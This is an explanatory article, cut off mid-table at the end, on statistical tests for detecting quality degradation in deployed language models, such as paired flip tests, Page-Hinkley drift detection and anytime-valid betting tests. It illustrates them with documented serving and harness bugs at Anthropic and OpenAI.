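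$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Kübler and colleagues call this the exact one-sided McNemar test. It is one-sided because it tests only for losses, which makes it better at detecting them.

Suppose the old model gets 520 of 1,000 items right and the new one gets 500. Of the 100 items whose result changed, 60 went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. If the models were equally accurate, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of at least 60 going from right to wrong would be about 0.028. The tester can therefore reject equal accuracy at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test.

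A tester with only the two totals would probably miss this loss. If the scores came from separate sets of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and a drop of 2 points would give a p-value of about 0.19. Most of that error comes from whether the items drawn happen to be easy or hard. When both models answer the same items, that variation affects both scores and cancels out. The standard error is then about $\sqrt{r/N}$, where $r$ is the flip rate, $(b+c)/N$. In the example, it is 1 point.

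The same formula gives the power of the test. At a false alarm rate of 5%,

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\delta\sqrt{\frac{N}{r}} - 1.645\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 1,000 items and a flip rate of 10%, the test detects a 2-point loss 64% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 1,550 items. A 1-point loss needs four times as many, and a 0.3-point loss needs about 69,000. For a loss of a given size, more flips make detection harder, because the surplus of right-to-wrong flips has to stand out among a larger number that cancel.

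Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, recommend doing this calculation before running any test. In their two-sided version, 500 items and a flip rate of 10% guarantee 80% power only for differences of about 4 points or more. They also found that rewording the prompt template moved MMLU scores by 2 to 10 points, while the largest effect of compression in their experiments was 3.2 points. The 2-to-10 range is rough because they tried only 50 questions per template, but the finding is a good reason to use the same template for both models.

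### What happened to 25,000 answers

Kübler and colleagues tried their test on six benchmarks with a total of 25,282 items. Most of their comparisons used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 16-bit precision on eight GPUs. They also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, but left out the mathematics benchmark for that model because a problem with reading the answers put even the baseline's score near zero.

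| Change | Flip rate | Accuracy lost (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: none, same test again | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B: one GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| 8B: different type of GPU | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B: different serving software | 2.8% | −0.08 | 0.79 |
| 8B: FP8 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B: KV-FP8 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 8B: 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 0.00001 |
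| 70B: KV-FP8 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

A negative loss means the score rose. In the first four rows, the weights are the same and the changes should in theory make no difference, yet they flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers. The test correctly found no loss in any of these rows. These percentages are averages, and flip rates varied widely between tasks. When the researchers simply ran the test again, 328 of the 331 flips were on the mathematics benchmark, where 6.6% of items flipped. Four of the other five benchmarks had no flips. A tester therefore needs a separate noise floor for each task.

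The two 8-bit variants of the 8B model are the most useful comparison. FP8 stores the model's weights in an 8-bit format, while KV-FP8 leaves the weights alone and uses 8 bits for the cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens. The two variants flipped almost the same share of answers. With FP8, 1,095 answers went from right to wrong and 1,106 from wrong to right, so there was no sign of a loss. With KV-FP8, the counts were 1,241 and 1,042, a split so uneven that it would occur by chance about once in 59,000 tests. The loss with KV-FP8 was only 0.79 points. That is 4.2 standard errors when the scores are paired by item, but it would have been only 1.8 standard errors if the scores had come from different items.

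The 0.29-point loss on the 70B model is weaker evidence. It comes from 453 flips in one direction and 395 in the other, and the test would detect a loss of that size only about 65% of the time. Kübler and colleagues also made 17 comparisons, and at a 5% false alarm rate, about one would be flagged even if no model had got worse. A small loss is still plausible because the same change clearly damaged the 8B model.

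A 4-bit copy of the 70B model fell from 57% to 18%. The researchers attributed this to an apparent bug in the serving software, because a spot check of the same weights in different software showed a much smaller drop.

With a reasoning model, testers often run each question several times and average the results. Counting every run as a new item would be a mistake. If 6 of 10 flips go from right to wrong, the p-value is 0.38. Repeating the same ten items ten times with the same results would produce 60 of 100 flips and a p-value of 0.028, though the tester would have learned nothing new. Kübler and colleagues instead average the runs for each item, so an item might score 0.7 for the old model and 0.5 for the new one. They then calculate the p-value with a permutation test that swaps the two models' scores within each item.

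They used this method on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, running each question 24 times. KV-FP8 had no detectable effect. Cutting the maximum context from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered the score by 7 points, although the weights were the same.

### Whether flips are themselves a sign of damage

The idea of counting flips in compressed models comes from Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They found that compressed models often matched the original's accuracy to within 2 points while more than 5% of answers flipped. They draw a different conclusion from flips, arguing that a high flip rate is a warning in itself because a compressed model should behave like the one it replaces.

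Models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, which helps explain why damage makes so many of them right, even though only one of the four options on a question is correct and any change to a right answer makes it wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the gap in probability between the first and second choices averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compressing the model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

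Suppose this model initially gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compression makes about 30 of those answers wrong and changes about 53 of the 400 wrong answers. If those 53 changed at random to one of the other three options, about 18 would become right. In practice more do, because the right answer is often the model's second choice, so the gains nearly offset the losses.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives how many choices should switch if compression acts like random noise. Let $g$ be the gap between the two highest logits, and suppose that compression adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. The gap then moves by an amount with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and the choice switches if the gap falls below zero. Averaging over all the gaps gives, for small $\sigma$,

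$$\text{share of choices that switch} \approx \frac{\rho(0)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the density of choices with a gap close to zero. If about 5% of choices have a gap under 0.1, the density is about 0.5, and noise of 0.1 would switch about 2.8% of them. A model with many near-ties can therefore have a high flip rate even if the disturbance is small.

To show that flips matter to users, Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation tasks that GPT-4 graded out of 10. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The researchers also read the answers and found that the compressed models made more mistakes and ignored more instructions. This evidence supports their case, but not very strongly. All six comparisons used the same baseline score, so if the baseline scored unusually high by chance, every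 compressed model would look worse. Two compressed versions of the 13-billion-parameter model scored about 0.3 higher than the original. The researchers attributed this to noise in the grading, and noise that large could also explain some of the losses.

Kübler and colleagues object that flips occur even in an unaltered model, and that FP8 would have exceeded a 5% limit on flips despite losing no measurable accuracy. They also consider a 2-point drop far too large to count as "no loss". MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so at a flip rate of 8% a drop of 1 point is more than four standard errors. Some of the models that Dutta and colleagues describe as equally accurate may therefore have been measurably worse.

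The objection is right that a high flip rate alone does not establish degradation, because it does not show which way the flips went. But a flip rate well above the noise floor shows that the model has changed, and, as Dutta and colleagues point out, a benchmark can miss damage to abilities it does not test. A high flip rate is therefore a good reason to test the model on more of the tasks customers use it for.

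### Combining several tasks

A tester who uses several benchmarks has to combine their results into one decision. Checking each benchmark separately at the 0.05 level would raise too many false alarms, because an unchanged model would fail at least one of six independent benchmarks about 26% of the time. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the results.

The pooled test adds up the flips from every task and treats them as one large benchmark. The maximum-drop test looks only at the task with the most lopsided flips, measured in standard errors, and uses simulated coin tosses to find how often the worst of that many tasks would look so bad by chance. Fisher's method computes a p-value $p_i$ for each of the $T$ tasks and combines them:

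$$\chi^2 = -2\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i$$

If no task has got worse, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $2T$ degrees of freedom, which gives the overall p-value.

Suppose five tasks have 100 flips each. The table shows the p-values for damage to one task and for milder damage to all five.

| Right-to-wrong flips | Pooled | Maximum drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 of 100 on one task, 50 of 100 on the others | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.026 |
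| 56 of 100 on every task | 0.004 | 0.52 | 0.029 |

The pooled test misses damage to a single task because the other four tasks dilute it. The maximum-drop test misses damage spread evenly across tasks because no single task looks unusual. Fisher's method detects both kinds of damage here but is never the most sensitive. Kübler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with up to 20 tasks.

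A real example is the 8B model with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations (the intermediate values in its calculations). It lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. But on the GPQA science questions, 17 of its 21 flips went from right to wrong, so the maximum-drop and Fisher p-values were both about 0.01. Seventeen flips are not many, so a sensible next step would be to try more science questions.

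Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. This catches more kinds of damage, but the false alarm rate can rise above 5%, to at most 15%. The maximum-drop and Fisher results also depend on how the tester divides the benchmarks into tasks, so the tester should fix the division before seeing the results. The pooled test does not depend on this division, but it gives large benchmarks most of the weight. In these experiments, MMLU-Pro supplied 48% of the items and IFEval, which tests instruction following, supplied 2%.

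### When the test finds no loss

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the new model is as good as the old one. Suppose 1,000 items produce 50 flips in each direction. The measured loss is zero, but its standard error is 1 point, so the data are compatible with a real loss of 1.5 points.

Singh therefore asks testers to choose a margin $m$ in advance, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. To have an 80% chance of showing that a model with no real loss is less than $m$ worse, a tester needs about

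$$N = r\left(\frac{2.49}{m}\right)^2$$

items. The typical flip rate for compressed models on MMLU is 14%, so a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 items and a margin of 1 point requires 8,656. Singh's own procedure also rules out an improvement larger than the margin, which takes a second test. The stated 80% then applies to each test separately. The chance that both succeed is only 60%, and raising it to 80% would take about 3,000 items instead of 2,164.

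Few published comparisons meet this standard. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. Among recent releases from one vendor, 17% of comparisons could show equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a detectable difference, and about 78% could show neither. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

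### Leaving out items that never flip

Items on which the two models agree add nothing to the paired test. The quantity that determines its power, $\delta\sqrt{N/r}$, simplifies to

$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

which does not contain $N$. A tester who knew in advance which items would flip could run only those and get the same result for much less money.

Kübler and colleagues tried to predict which items would flip. They ran the original 8B model ten times on the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3, then dropped the items it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 items (57%) contained 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by KV-FP8 and 2,116 of the 2,472 caused by 4-bit weights. Testing only these items therefore means running 43% fewer items but missing 11% to 14% of the flips.

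The lost flips may matter out of proportion to their number, because they include items that the original model reliably got right. Random sampling identifies the items on which a model's answers vary, and small numerical errors tend to flip these. A different kind of fault could make the model fail at something it had always done well. In March 2023, GPT-4 gave consistent answers about whether a number was prime when the researchers repeated a question, so this method would probably have discarded many of the questions on which its answers later reversed.

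Keeping a random sample of the stable items reduces this risk. Suppose a tester keeps 500 items that the old model always got right, and a fault breaks 1% of them. On average, five answers flip, all from right to wrong, which gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. A fault that affects one item in a thousand would probably still go undetected. The trimmed set also no longer measures overall accuracy because it leaves out the easiest and hardest questions, so a 2-point drop on it corresponds to a smaller drop on the full benchmark.

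## Repeated testing, false alarms and real incidents

The tests described so far make one comparison, but a monitor repeats that comparison every day, and each repeat can raise a false alarm. A daily test with a false alarm rate of 5% raises about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changes. By the fourteenth day, the chance of at least one false alarm is above 50%.

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, part of the documentation for the GLIDE software library, calls this problem "peeking". In its example, a team has an AI judge grade a batch of customer conversations every week and raises an alarm as soon as the confidence interval crosses a limit. Monitoring more models makes the problem worse. Three daily tests on each of 25 models would give nearly four false alarms a day. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a 2026 workshop paper, warns that frequent false alerts lead to alarm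 fatigue.

A tester could keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% by dividing 5% by 365, which gives a daily significance level of about 0.014%. But a day's score would then have to fall 3.6 standard errors below baseline to raise an alarm, instead of 1.6. If a lasting fault lowered the score by 2 standard errors, this stricter test would catch it on only about 1 day in 20, even though a week of such scores would be overwhelming evidence of a fault.

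### Adding up small shortfalls

Sequential methods accumulate evidence from one day to the next. One family of them is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page that CapyMOA's *PageHinkley* gives as its reference. A version called the Page-Hinkley test is in daily use at AI Stupid Level, a website that retests 25 commercial models on a schedule. According to AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift*, the site takes each day's score $x_t$, computes the average $\bar{x}_t$ of all scores since the last restart, and updates a running total:

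$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (\bar{x}_t - x_t - \delta)$$

On a scale of 0 to 100, the tolerance $\delta$ is 1 point. The total rises on days when the score is more than 1 point below average and falls when it is higher than that. The alarm goes off when the total is more than $\lambda$ above its lowest value so far. For coding and reasoning, $\lambda$ is 30 points.

Suppose the average is 80, and a fault lowers the score to about 75 from day 4 onward.

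| Day | Score | Added to total | Total | Height above lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 78 | +1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 81 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 74 | +5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 76 | +3 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 75 | +4 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 | 75 | +4 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 74 | +5 | 17 | 21 |
| 9 | 76 | +3 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 75 | +4 | 24 | 28 |
| 11 | 74 | +5 | 29 | 33 |

The alarm goes off on day 11, the eighth day of the fault, although no single score was more than 6 points below average. The test has to measure from the lowest total because the tolerance subtracts a point a day. After a normal year the total would be around −365, and a test that used the total alone would take about three months to detect the same fault.

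The example holds the average at 80, but in practice bad days pull it down, which limits what the test can detect. Suppose a model has 30 days of history when its score falls by 2 points. The height grows by almost 1 point a day at first. But the average keeps falling toward the new level, so the height peaks at about 11 points after a month, far short of the 30 needed for an alarm. AI Stupid Level therefore warns that the test will miss lasting falls of about 2 points or less.

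The site also measured the test's errors by simulation, adding drops of known size to otherwise stable series of scores. The table shows the share of drops that the test detected within 30 days and the median delay.

| Day-to-day standard deviation | 3-point fall | 5-point fall | 10-point fall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | 100%, 3 days | none in 44,000 days |
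| 3 points | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 100%, 3 days | 1 in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 99%, 2 days | 1 in about 180 days |

With a standard deviation of 3 points, an ordinary daily test at the 5% level would catch a 5-point fall about half the time each day, but would raise a false alarm every 20 days. Page-Hinkley typically takes a week to catch the fall and raises a false alarm every 12 years. The noisiest scores give the shortest delays because random variation sometimes pushes the running total over the threshold early, and the same variation causes the false alarms.

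An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund shows how much the choice of threshold matters. If scores vary independently from day to day with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average number of days between false alarms is about

$$\frac{e^{2kb}-2kb-1}{2k^2}, \qquad k=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}, \quad b=\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}+1.17$$

For a standard deviation of 5 points and a threshold of 30, this gives about 170 days, close to the simulated 180. A threshold of 15 gives 33 days, and a threshold of 60 gives about 2,300. A 5-point fall takes roughly 4, 8 and 16 days to catch at thresholds of 15, 30 and 60. Doubling the threshold roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms many times rarer.

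AI Stupid Level uses a threshold of 50 for its tests of how well models use software tools, because those scores are noisier, and the total must stay above the threshold for three days in a row. The site estimates that this reduces false alarms across all its models from about two a month to one every three or four months. However, the test then catches a 3-point fall within 30 days less than half the time.

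Real scores may cause more false alarms than simulated ones. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) reports seven alerts in 1,332 model-days that no other evidence supported, or about one every 190 model-days. Some may have been real, and the detector may have had different settings then. But the same document reports a standard deviation of 2.8 points for scores within a day and 8.4 points for daily medians. If scores varied independently, daily medians would vary less than single scores, so something seems to raise or lower all of a day's scores together. Running more probes on the same day would not average that out.

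### Tests that allow constant checking

Page-Hinkley limits how often false alarms occur, but even an unchanged model will eventually set it off. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the tester checks the results. GLIDE provides a monitor designed to stay valid under repeated checks, and GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* evaluates such monitors by false alarm rate, power and speed of detection.

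A tester can build an anytime-valid test as a series of bets at fair odds. Suppose a trusted copy of a model and the live endpoint answer the same new questions, and the tester looks only at those that exactly one of them gets right. If the endpoint has not changed, it will be wrong on half of these questions on average. The tester starts with \$1 and, on each of these questions, bets a fifth of the current money that the endpoint is wrong. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8.

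On an unchanged endpoint, these bets have no expected profit. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money $W_t$ ever reaches a given level:

$$P\left(\max_t W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the chance of ever reaching \$20 when there is no fault is at most 5%, so the tester can check after every question for years and raise the alarm at \$20. If a fault makes the endpoint the wrong one 60% of the time, reaching \$20 takes about 150 of these questions. A test with a fixed size of 100 would reject the null hypothesis on a 60–40 split, so being able to check at any time requires about 50% more questions.

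Detection takes much longer if the fault starts late. After 500 such questions on an unchanged endpoint, the tester would typically have less than a hundredth of a cent left and, once the fault began, would need about 650 more questions to reach \$20. Page-Hinkley avoids this delay by measuring from the lowest total. A tester who prefers betting can start again with a new dollar every month, but each restart carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

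### What 50 tasks a day can detect

Marginlab, a company with no ties to the model developers, runs the best-known public tracker of Claude Code. Every day it has Claude Code attempt 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software engineering problems. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that the tracker runs Claude Code's own command-line program without a custom harness, so it tests the weights, the serving stack and Anthropic's harness together. The tracker also records run time, cost and the number of tokens and tool calls.

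Fifty tasks are too few to reveal anything but a collapse in a single day. If the usual pass rate is $p$, the tester ran $m$ tasks for the baseline and $n$ for the new result, the difference has to exceed

$$1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. A baseline without error corresponds to an infinite $m$. With a pass rate of 58%, the thresholds are as follows, in percentage points.

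| New tasks | Threshold, exact baseline | Threshold, baseline from equally many tasks | Fall caught 80% of the time, exact baseline | Fall caught 80% of the time, baseline from equally many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (a day) | 13.7 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 27.7 |
| 350 (a week) | 5.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5.2 |

A real fall exactly as large as the threshold would raise an alarm only about half the time, so the last two columns better show what a tracker can detect. When the baseline comes from as many tasks as the new result, error in the baseline makes every figure about 41% larger. Marginlab's published thresholds of 13.8, 4.8 and 2.3 points are close to the figures for an exact baseline.

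These calculations treat every attempt as a random draw from all possible tasks. If the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks, differences in difficulty between tasks no longer add noise. Suppose 40% of tasks always pass, 30% always fail and 30% pass half the time. Only the last group adds noise, and the daily threshold with an exact baseline drops from 13.7 points to about 7.6. But the result would then apply only to those 50 tasks.

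Running more tasks is expensive. The tracker's developer said on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the daily confidence intervals were "not super useful" and that 50 tasks would cost \$100 to \$150 a day at API prices. In another Hacker News discussion, Ofir Press, a co-author of the SWE-bench benchmark, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. At the same prices, that would cost \$3,000 to \$9,000 a day.

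The tester's own computers also have to stay the same. Anthropic found that giving the test machines five times as much memory raised the score on SWE-bench by 1.54 points. If a tracker moved to machines with more memory, the higher score could hide a small fall in the model's performance.

AI Stupid Level tries to detect sudden collapses more cheaply. Every hour, it sends two fixed programming problems twice each, then compares the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours with the preceding week. It raises an alarm if the score has fallen by at least 12 points and a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, gives a p-value below 0.01. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reports that, in a replay of past data, artificial falls from 100 to 50 set off the alarm in all 22 trials, with a median delay of four hours. However, a fault that halves the score is easy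 to detect, and most of the known incidents were much milder.

The site has since retracted all 446 incidents raised by an earlier version of this hourly test. Until September 13, 2026, that version raised an incident whenever the 24-hour average fell by 10%, without any significance test, and it cut off answers at 500 tokens. The site also found that it had been returning tool-call results in a format that led some models to repeat the calls, so the tool-use scores had partly measured its own test harness. On November 8, 2026, with the corrected tests, none of its 75 Page-Hinkley detectors showed an alarm.

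### Three serving bugs in August and September 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's routing software began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which produced worse answers. According to Anthropic, a routine change to load balancing on August 29 then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. The company deployed a fix on September 4.

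With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a tester who sent 200 independent probes would have had a 20% chance of missing the faulty servers, since 0.992 to the power of 200 is about 0.20. A single bad answer would not have revealed the fault either, because it looks like ordinary variation. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally solved 58% of a tester's tasks and failed every misrouted one. The overall pass rate would have dropped by less than half a point, and the tester would have needed about 89,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 16% misrouted, the pass rate would have dropped by about 9 points, and about 220 tasks would have been enough if the tester had run them during that hour.

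The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. If a tester had sent the 200 probes as ten conversations of 20 requests each, and every conversation had stayed on one server, the tester would have had only ten independent chances to reach a faulty server, and a 92% chance of never reaching one. Starting a new conversation for each probe avoids this problem. Stickiness also concentrated the damage on particular users, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The chance of detecting the bug also depended on where the tester bought access, since on Google's cloud platform it affected fewer than 1 request in 250,000.

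The second bug was easier to spot. From August 25, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. A simple check for unexpected characters would have found this without a baseline, and Anthropic has added such a check to its deployment process. The bug also produced obvious syntax errors in code, which a tester could find by running the code.

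The third was the compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. A good probe would be a prompt with one nearly certain answer, such as a request to repeat a word. An unchanged model almost never gets this wrong, so even a few errors in a thousand would stand out. Border inputs would be a poor choice, because if two tokens tie and the software drops one, the model outputs the other, which is already in the baseline. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes, and turning debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear, so probes would have to run on the live servers under normal load.

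Anthropic's checks did not catch the degradation. The company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try out changes, and releases them to a small group first. It gives several reasons for the failure. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its final answers could still pass. The evaluations were noisy, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems.

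Users noticed the problems first, but their reports were hard to interpret. Early August's complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. They jumped on August 29, but the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Reports about Claude Opus 3 later led it to withdraw the faulty sampling code from that model too. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, which helps explain the slow response. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

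### January 2026: an alarm and a fault that do not match

In late January 2026, Marginlab's tracker showed that Claude Code's pass rate over the past month was about 54%, down from a baseline of 58%, and labelled the drop statistically significant. Thariq, of Anthropic's Claude Code team, replied on Hacker News that the company had introduced a harness fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. The independent tracker therefore appeared to have detected a real fault.

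The fault is unlikely to have caused the whole 4-point fall in the average pass rate. If it affected 2 of 30 daily runs, the pass rate on those two days would have had to be 60 points below the usual 58%, which is impossible. The fault could have affected three runs, and the average may have covered only about 22, because the tracker's chart began on January 8. Even then, the pass rate on those three days would have had to drop by 29 points, to half its usual level. Commenters at the time were discussing a reading of 50%, and three days at that level would account for only about 1 of the 4 points.

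Error in the baseline could explain much of the rest. Over 22 days, the tracker would have run about 1,100 tasks. With that many, a 4-point fall is 2.7 standard errors if the baseline is exact, but 1.9, just short of significance, if the baseline was measured on the same number of tasks. One commenter objected that the tracker seemed to ignore the baseline's uncertainty, and another asked whether January 8 had been an unusually good day. Claude Code also receives frequent updates, any of which could have lowered the score a little.

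The fault was real, but the alarm is weak evidence that the tracker detected it. Only a probe that went through Claude Code could have detected the fault, and the tracker did go through it. But with 150 tasks over three days and an exact baseline, performance would have had to fall by about 11 points for the tracker to catch the fault 80% of the time. Thariq gave no figure for how much the fault had lowered performance. One commenter suggested running the same tasks on an open-weight model as a control, which would at least show whether the tester's own equipment had changed.

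### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next decline lasted longer and had three causes, all in the harness. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic said its internal tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. Users disagreed, and the company restored the old default on April 7.

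On March 26, Anthropic introduced the bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning after an idle hour, in a change meant to save users money. Anthropic caches recent conversations so that it does not have to process them again on every turn, but drops them from the cache after a period of inactivity. InfoQ reports that Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the example of a user who returned to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and used up much of their allowance with one message. The change should have removed old reasoning only once, when the user returned. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

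The third change was an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic added it on April 16 with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, after several weeks of testing had found no problem. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and on one of them the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. The company removed it on April 20.

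None of these changes affected the API, so no number of probes sent there could have detected them. Each change would also have required a different probe.

Lower effort would have shown up in ordinary coding tasks run through Claude Code, provided the tester did not change the effort setting. The change lasted 34 days, long enough to run 1,700 tasks at 50 a day. With an exact baseline, that is enough to detect a fall of about 3.4 points 80% of the time. The actual fall may have been smaller, since Anthropic's own tests found only a slight loss. Tokens per task would probably have been a more sensitive measure, because less effort means less reasoning.

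To catch the lost reasoning, a tester would have had to start a task, leave it for more than an hour, and then return and continue for several turns. A benchmark that runs each task from start to finish would never trigger the bug, however many tasks it has. Anthropic's automated tests and its employees' everyday use missed it too. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find, one by hiding it in most command-line sessions, and the company took more than a week to identify the cause. Every turn that dropped old reasoning also missed the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why users' allowances ran out faster than expected. A monitor that recorded cache misses might have shown the problem sooner than one that scored answers.

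The brevity instruction was in place for four days. If it lowered a 58% pass rate by 3 points, a tracker with 50 tasks a day and an exact baseline would have had about a 14% chance of detecting the drop in that time. The tracker would have needed about 2,100 tasks for an 80% chance. A Page-Hinkley detector like AI Stupid Level's would not have helped with Opus 4.7, because the model was new and the detector needs ten days of results before it can raise an alarm.

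Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, which made the decline look general and inconsistent. As in 2025, Anthropic struggled to tell the first complaints from normal feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product initially reproduced the problem. The company says it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

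Some of those users had detailed records. DEV Community describes an analysis of 6,852 logged Claude Code sessions by the team of Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD. According to figures from that analysis on danyuchn's blog, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit in the baseline period but only 2.0 from March, and the share of edits it made without first reading the file rose from 6% to 34%. These changes are much larger than a few points on a benchmark. But the logs recorded ordinary work, so a change in the team's projects or habits could also have affected the figures. A fixed set of tasks would rule that out, and a tester could count file reads on those tasks as easily as passes.

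Users were better at noticing the decline than at explaining it. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published a week before Anthropic's explanation, linked the dispute to a wider trend toward reserving the best AI for those who pay more. Fortune (2026) expected the company's admission to add to speculation that it was short of computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Two of the faults were accidental, but Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort, trading some quality for speed. It announced that change in the product, and most users kept the new default.

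Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, release risky changes gradually and have more employees use the same version as the public. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.7, given enough context, could spot the idle-session bug by reviewing the faulty code, while Opus 4.6 could not. For a bug that appears only in unusual conditions, reviewing the code may be more practical than finding a probe that triggers it.

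### Similar reports about OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI has had similar trouble with Codex, its programming assistant, and investigated after complaints in the autumn of 2025. Its October 31 report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), attributes the trouble to several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behavior, and describes no single large fault behind a steady decline. Some of these problems came from new features such as compaction, which condenses a long conversation to make room for more.

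The investigation missed at least one fault in the harness. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch traced it to a security change in the Codex command-line program that reached users on October 1, a month before OpenAI's report. johnzfitch submitted the cause, a way to reproduce the fault and benchmark results on January 8, 2026. A fix followed the next day, more than three months after the change reached users.

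In February 2026, some users who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex found that OpenAI was sending their requests to the older GPT-5.2 without telling them. One user, who posted about it on Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026), noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different, then turned on detailed logs and saw the older model's name in the response. Checking that name takes almost no effort and needs no statistics, but it works only if the provider reports the name honestly. The switch affected only some accounts, so a public tracker with a single account could easily have missed it.

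A shorter incident followed. According to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Codex lead Thibault Sottiaux acknowledged on May 15 that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and said the next day that they were fixed. In AI Stupid Level's simulations, a daily Page-Hinkley test typically took two or three days to detect even a 10-point drop, so it would probably have raised an alarm at about the time OpenAI finished fixing the bugs.

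## What can serve as an AI model's unimpaired baseline

Marginlab's January alarm was hard to interpret partly because its baseline might have been unusually high. Any test that compares a model with its own past has this weakness. People who test drivers know what unimpaired state to look for, because a driver who is rested and sober is in roughly the same condition each time. A sceptic can argue that a model has no such state, and that its baseline only records how it happened to behave when first measured. Its provider may change the weights, the serving stack or the harness at any time, and its scores depend on settings the tester chose.

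The best argument for using a stored copy of a model's weights as the baseline is that it can sit on a disk for years without changing. The copy does not tire or learn from the test, and a tester can run it alongside the deployed system on identical inputs. Testers have no rested copy of a driver to run this way, so they rely on records from another day, and differences in practice, time of day and undetected sleep loss can distort the comparison.

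### Who holds the weights

Which side is right depends on what the tester can run.

| What the tester has | Baseline | Who can check it | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
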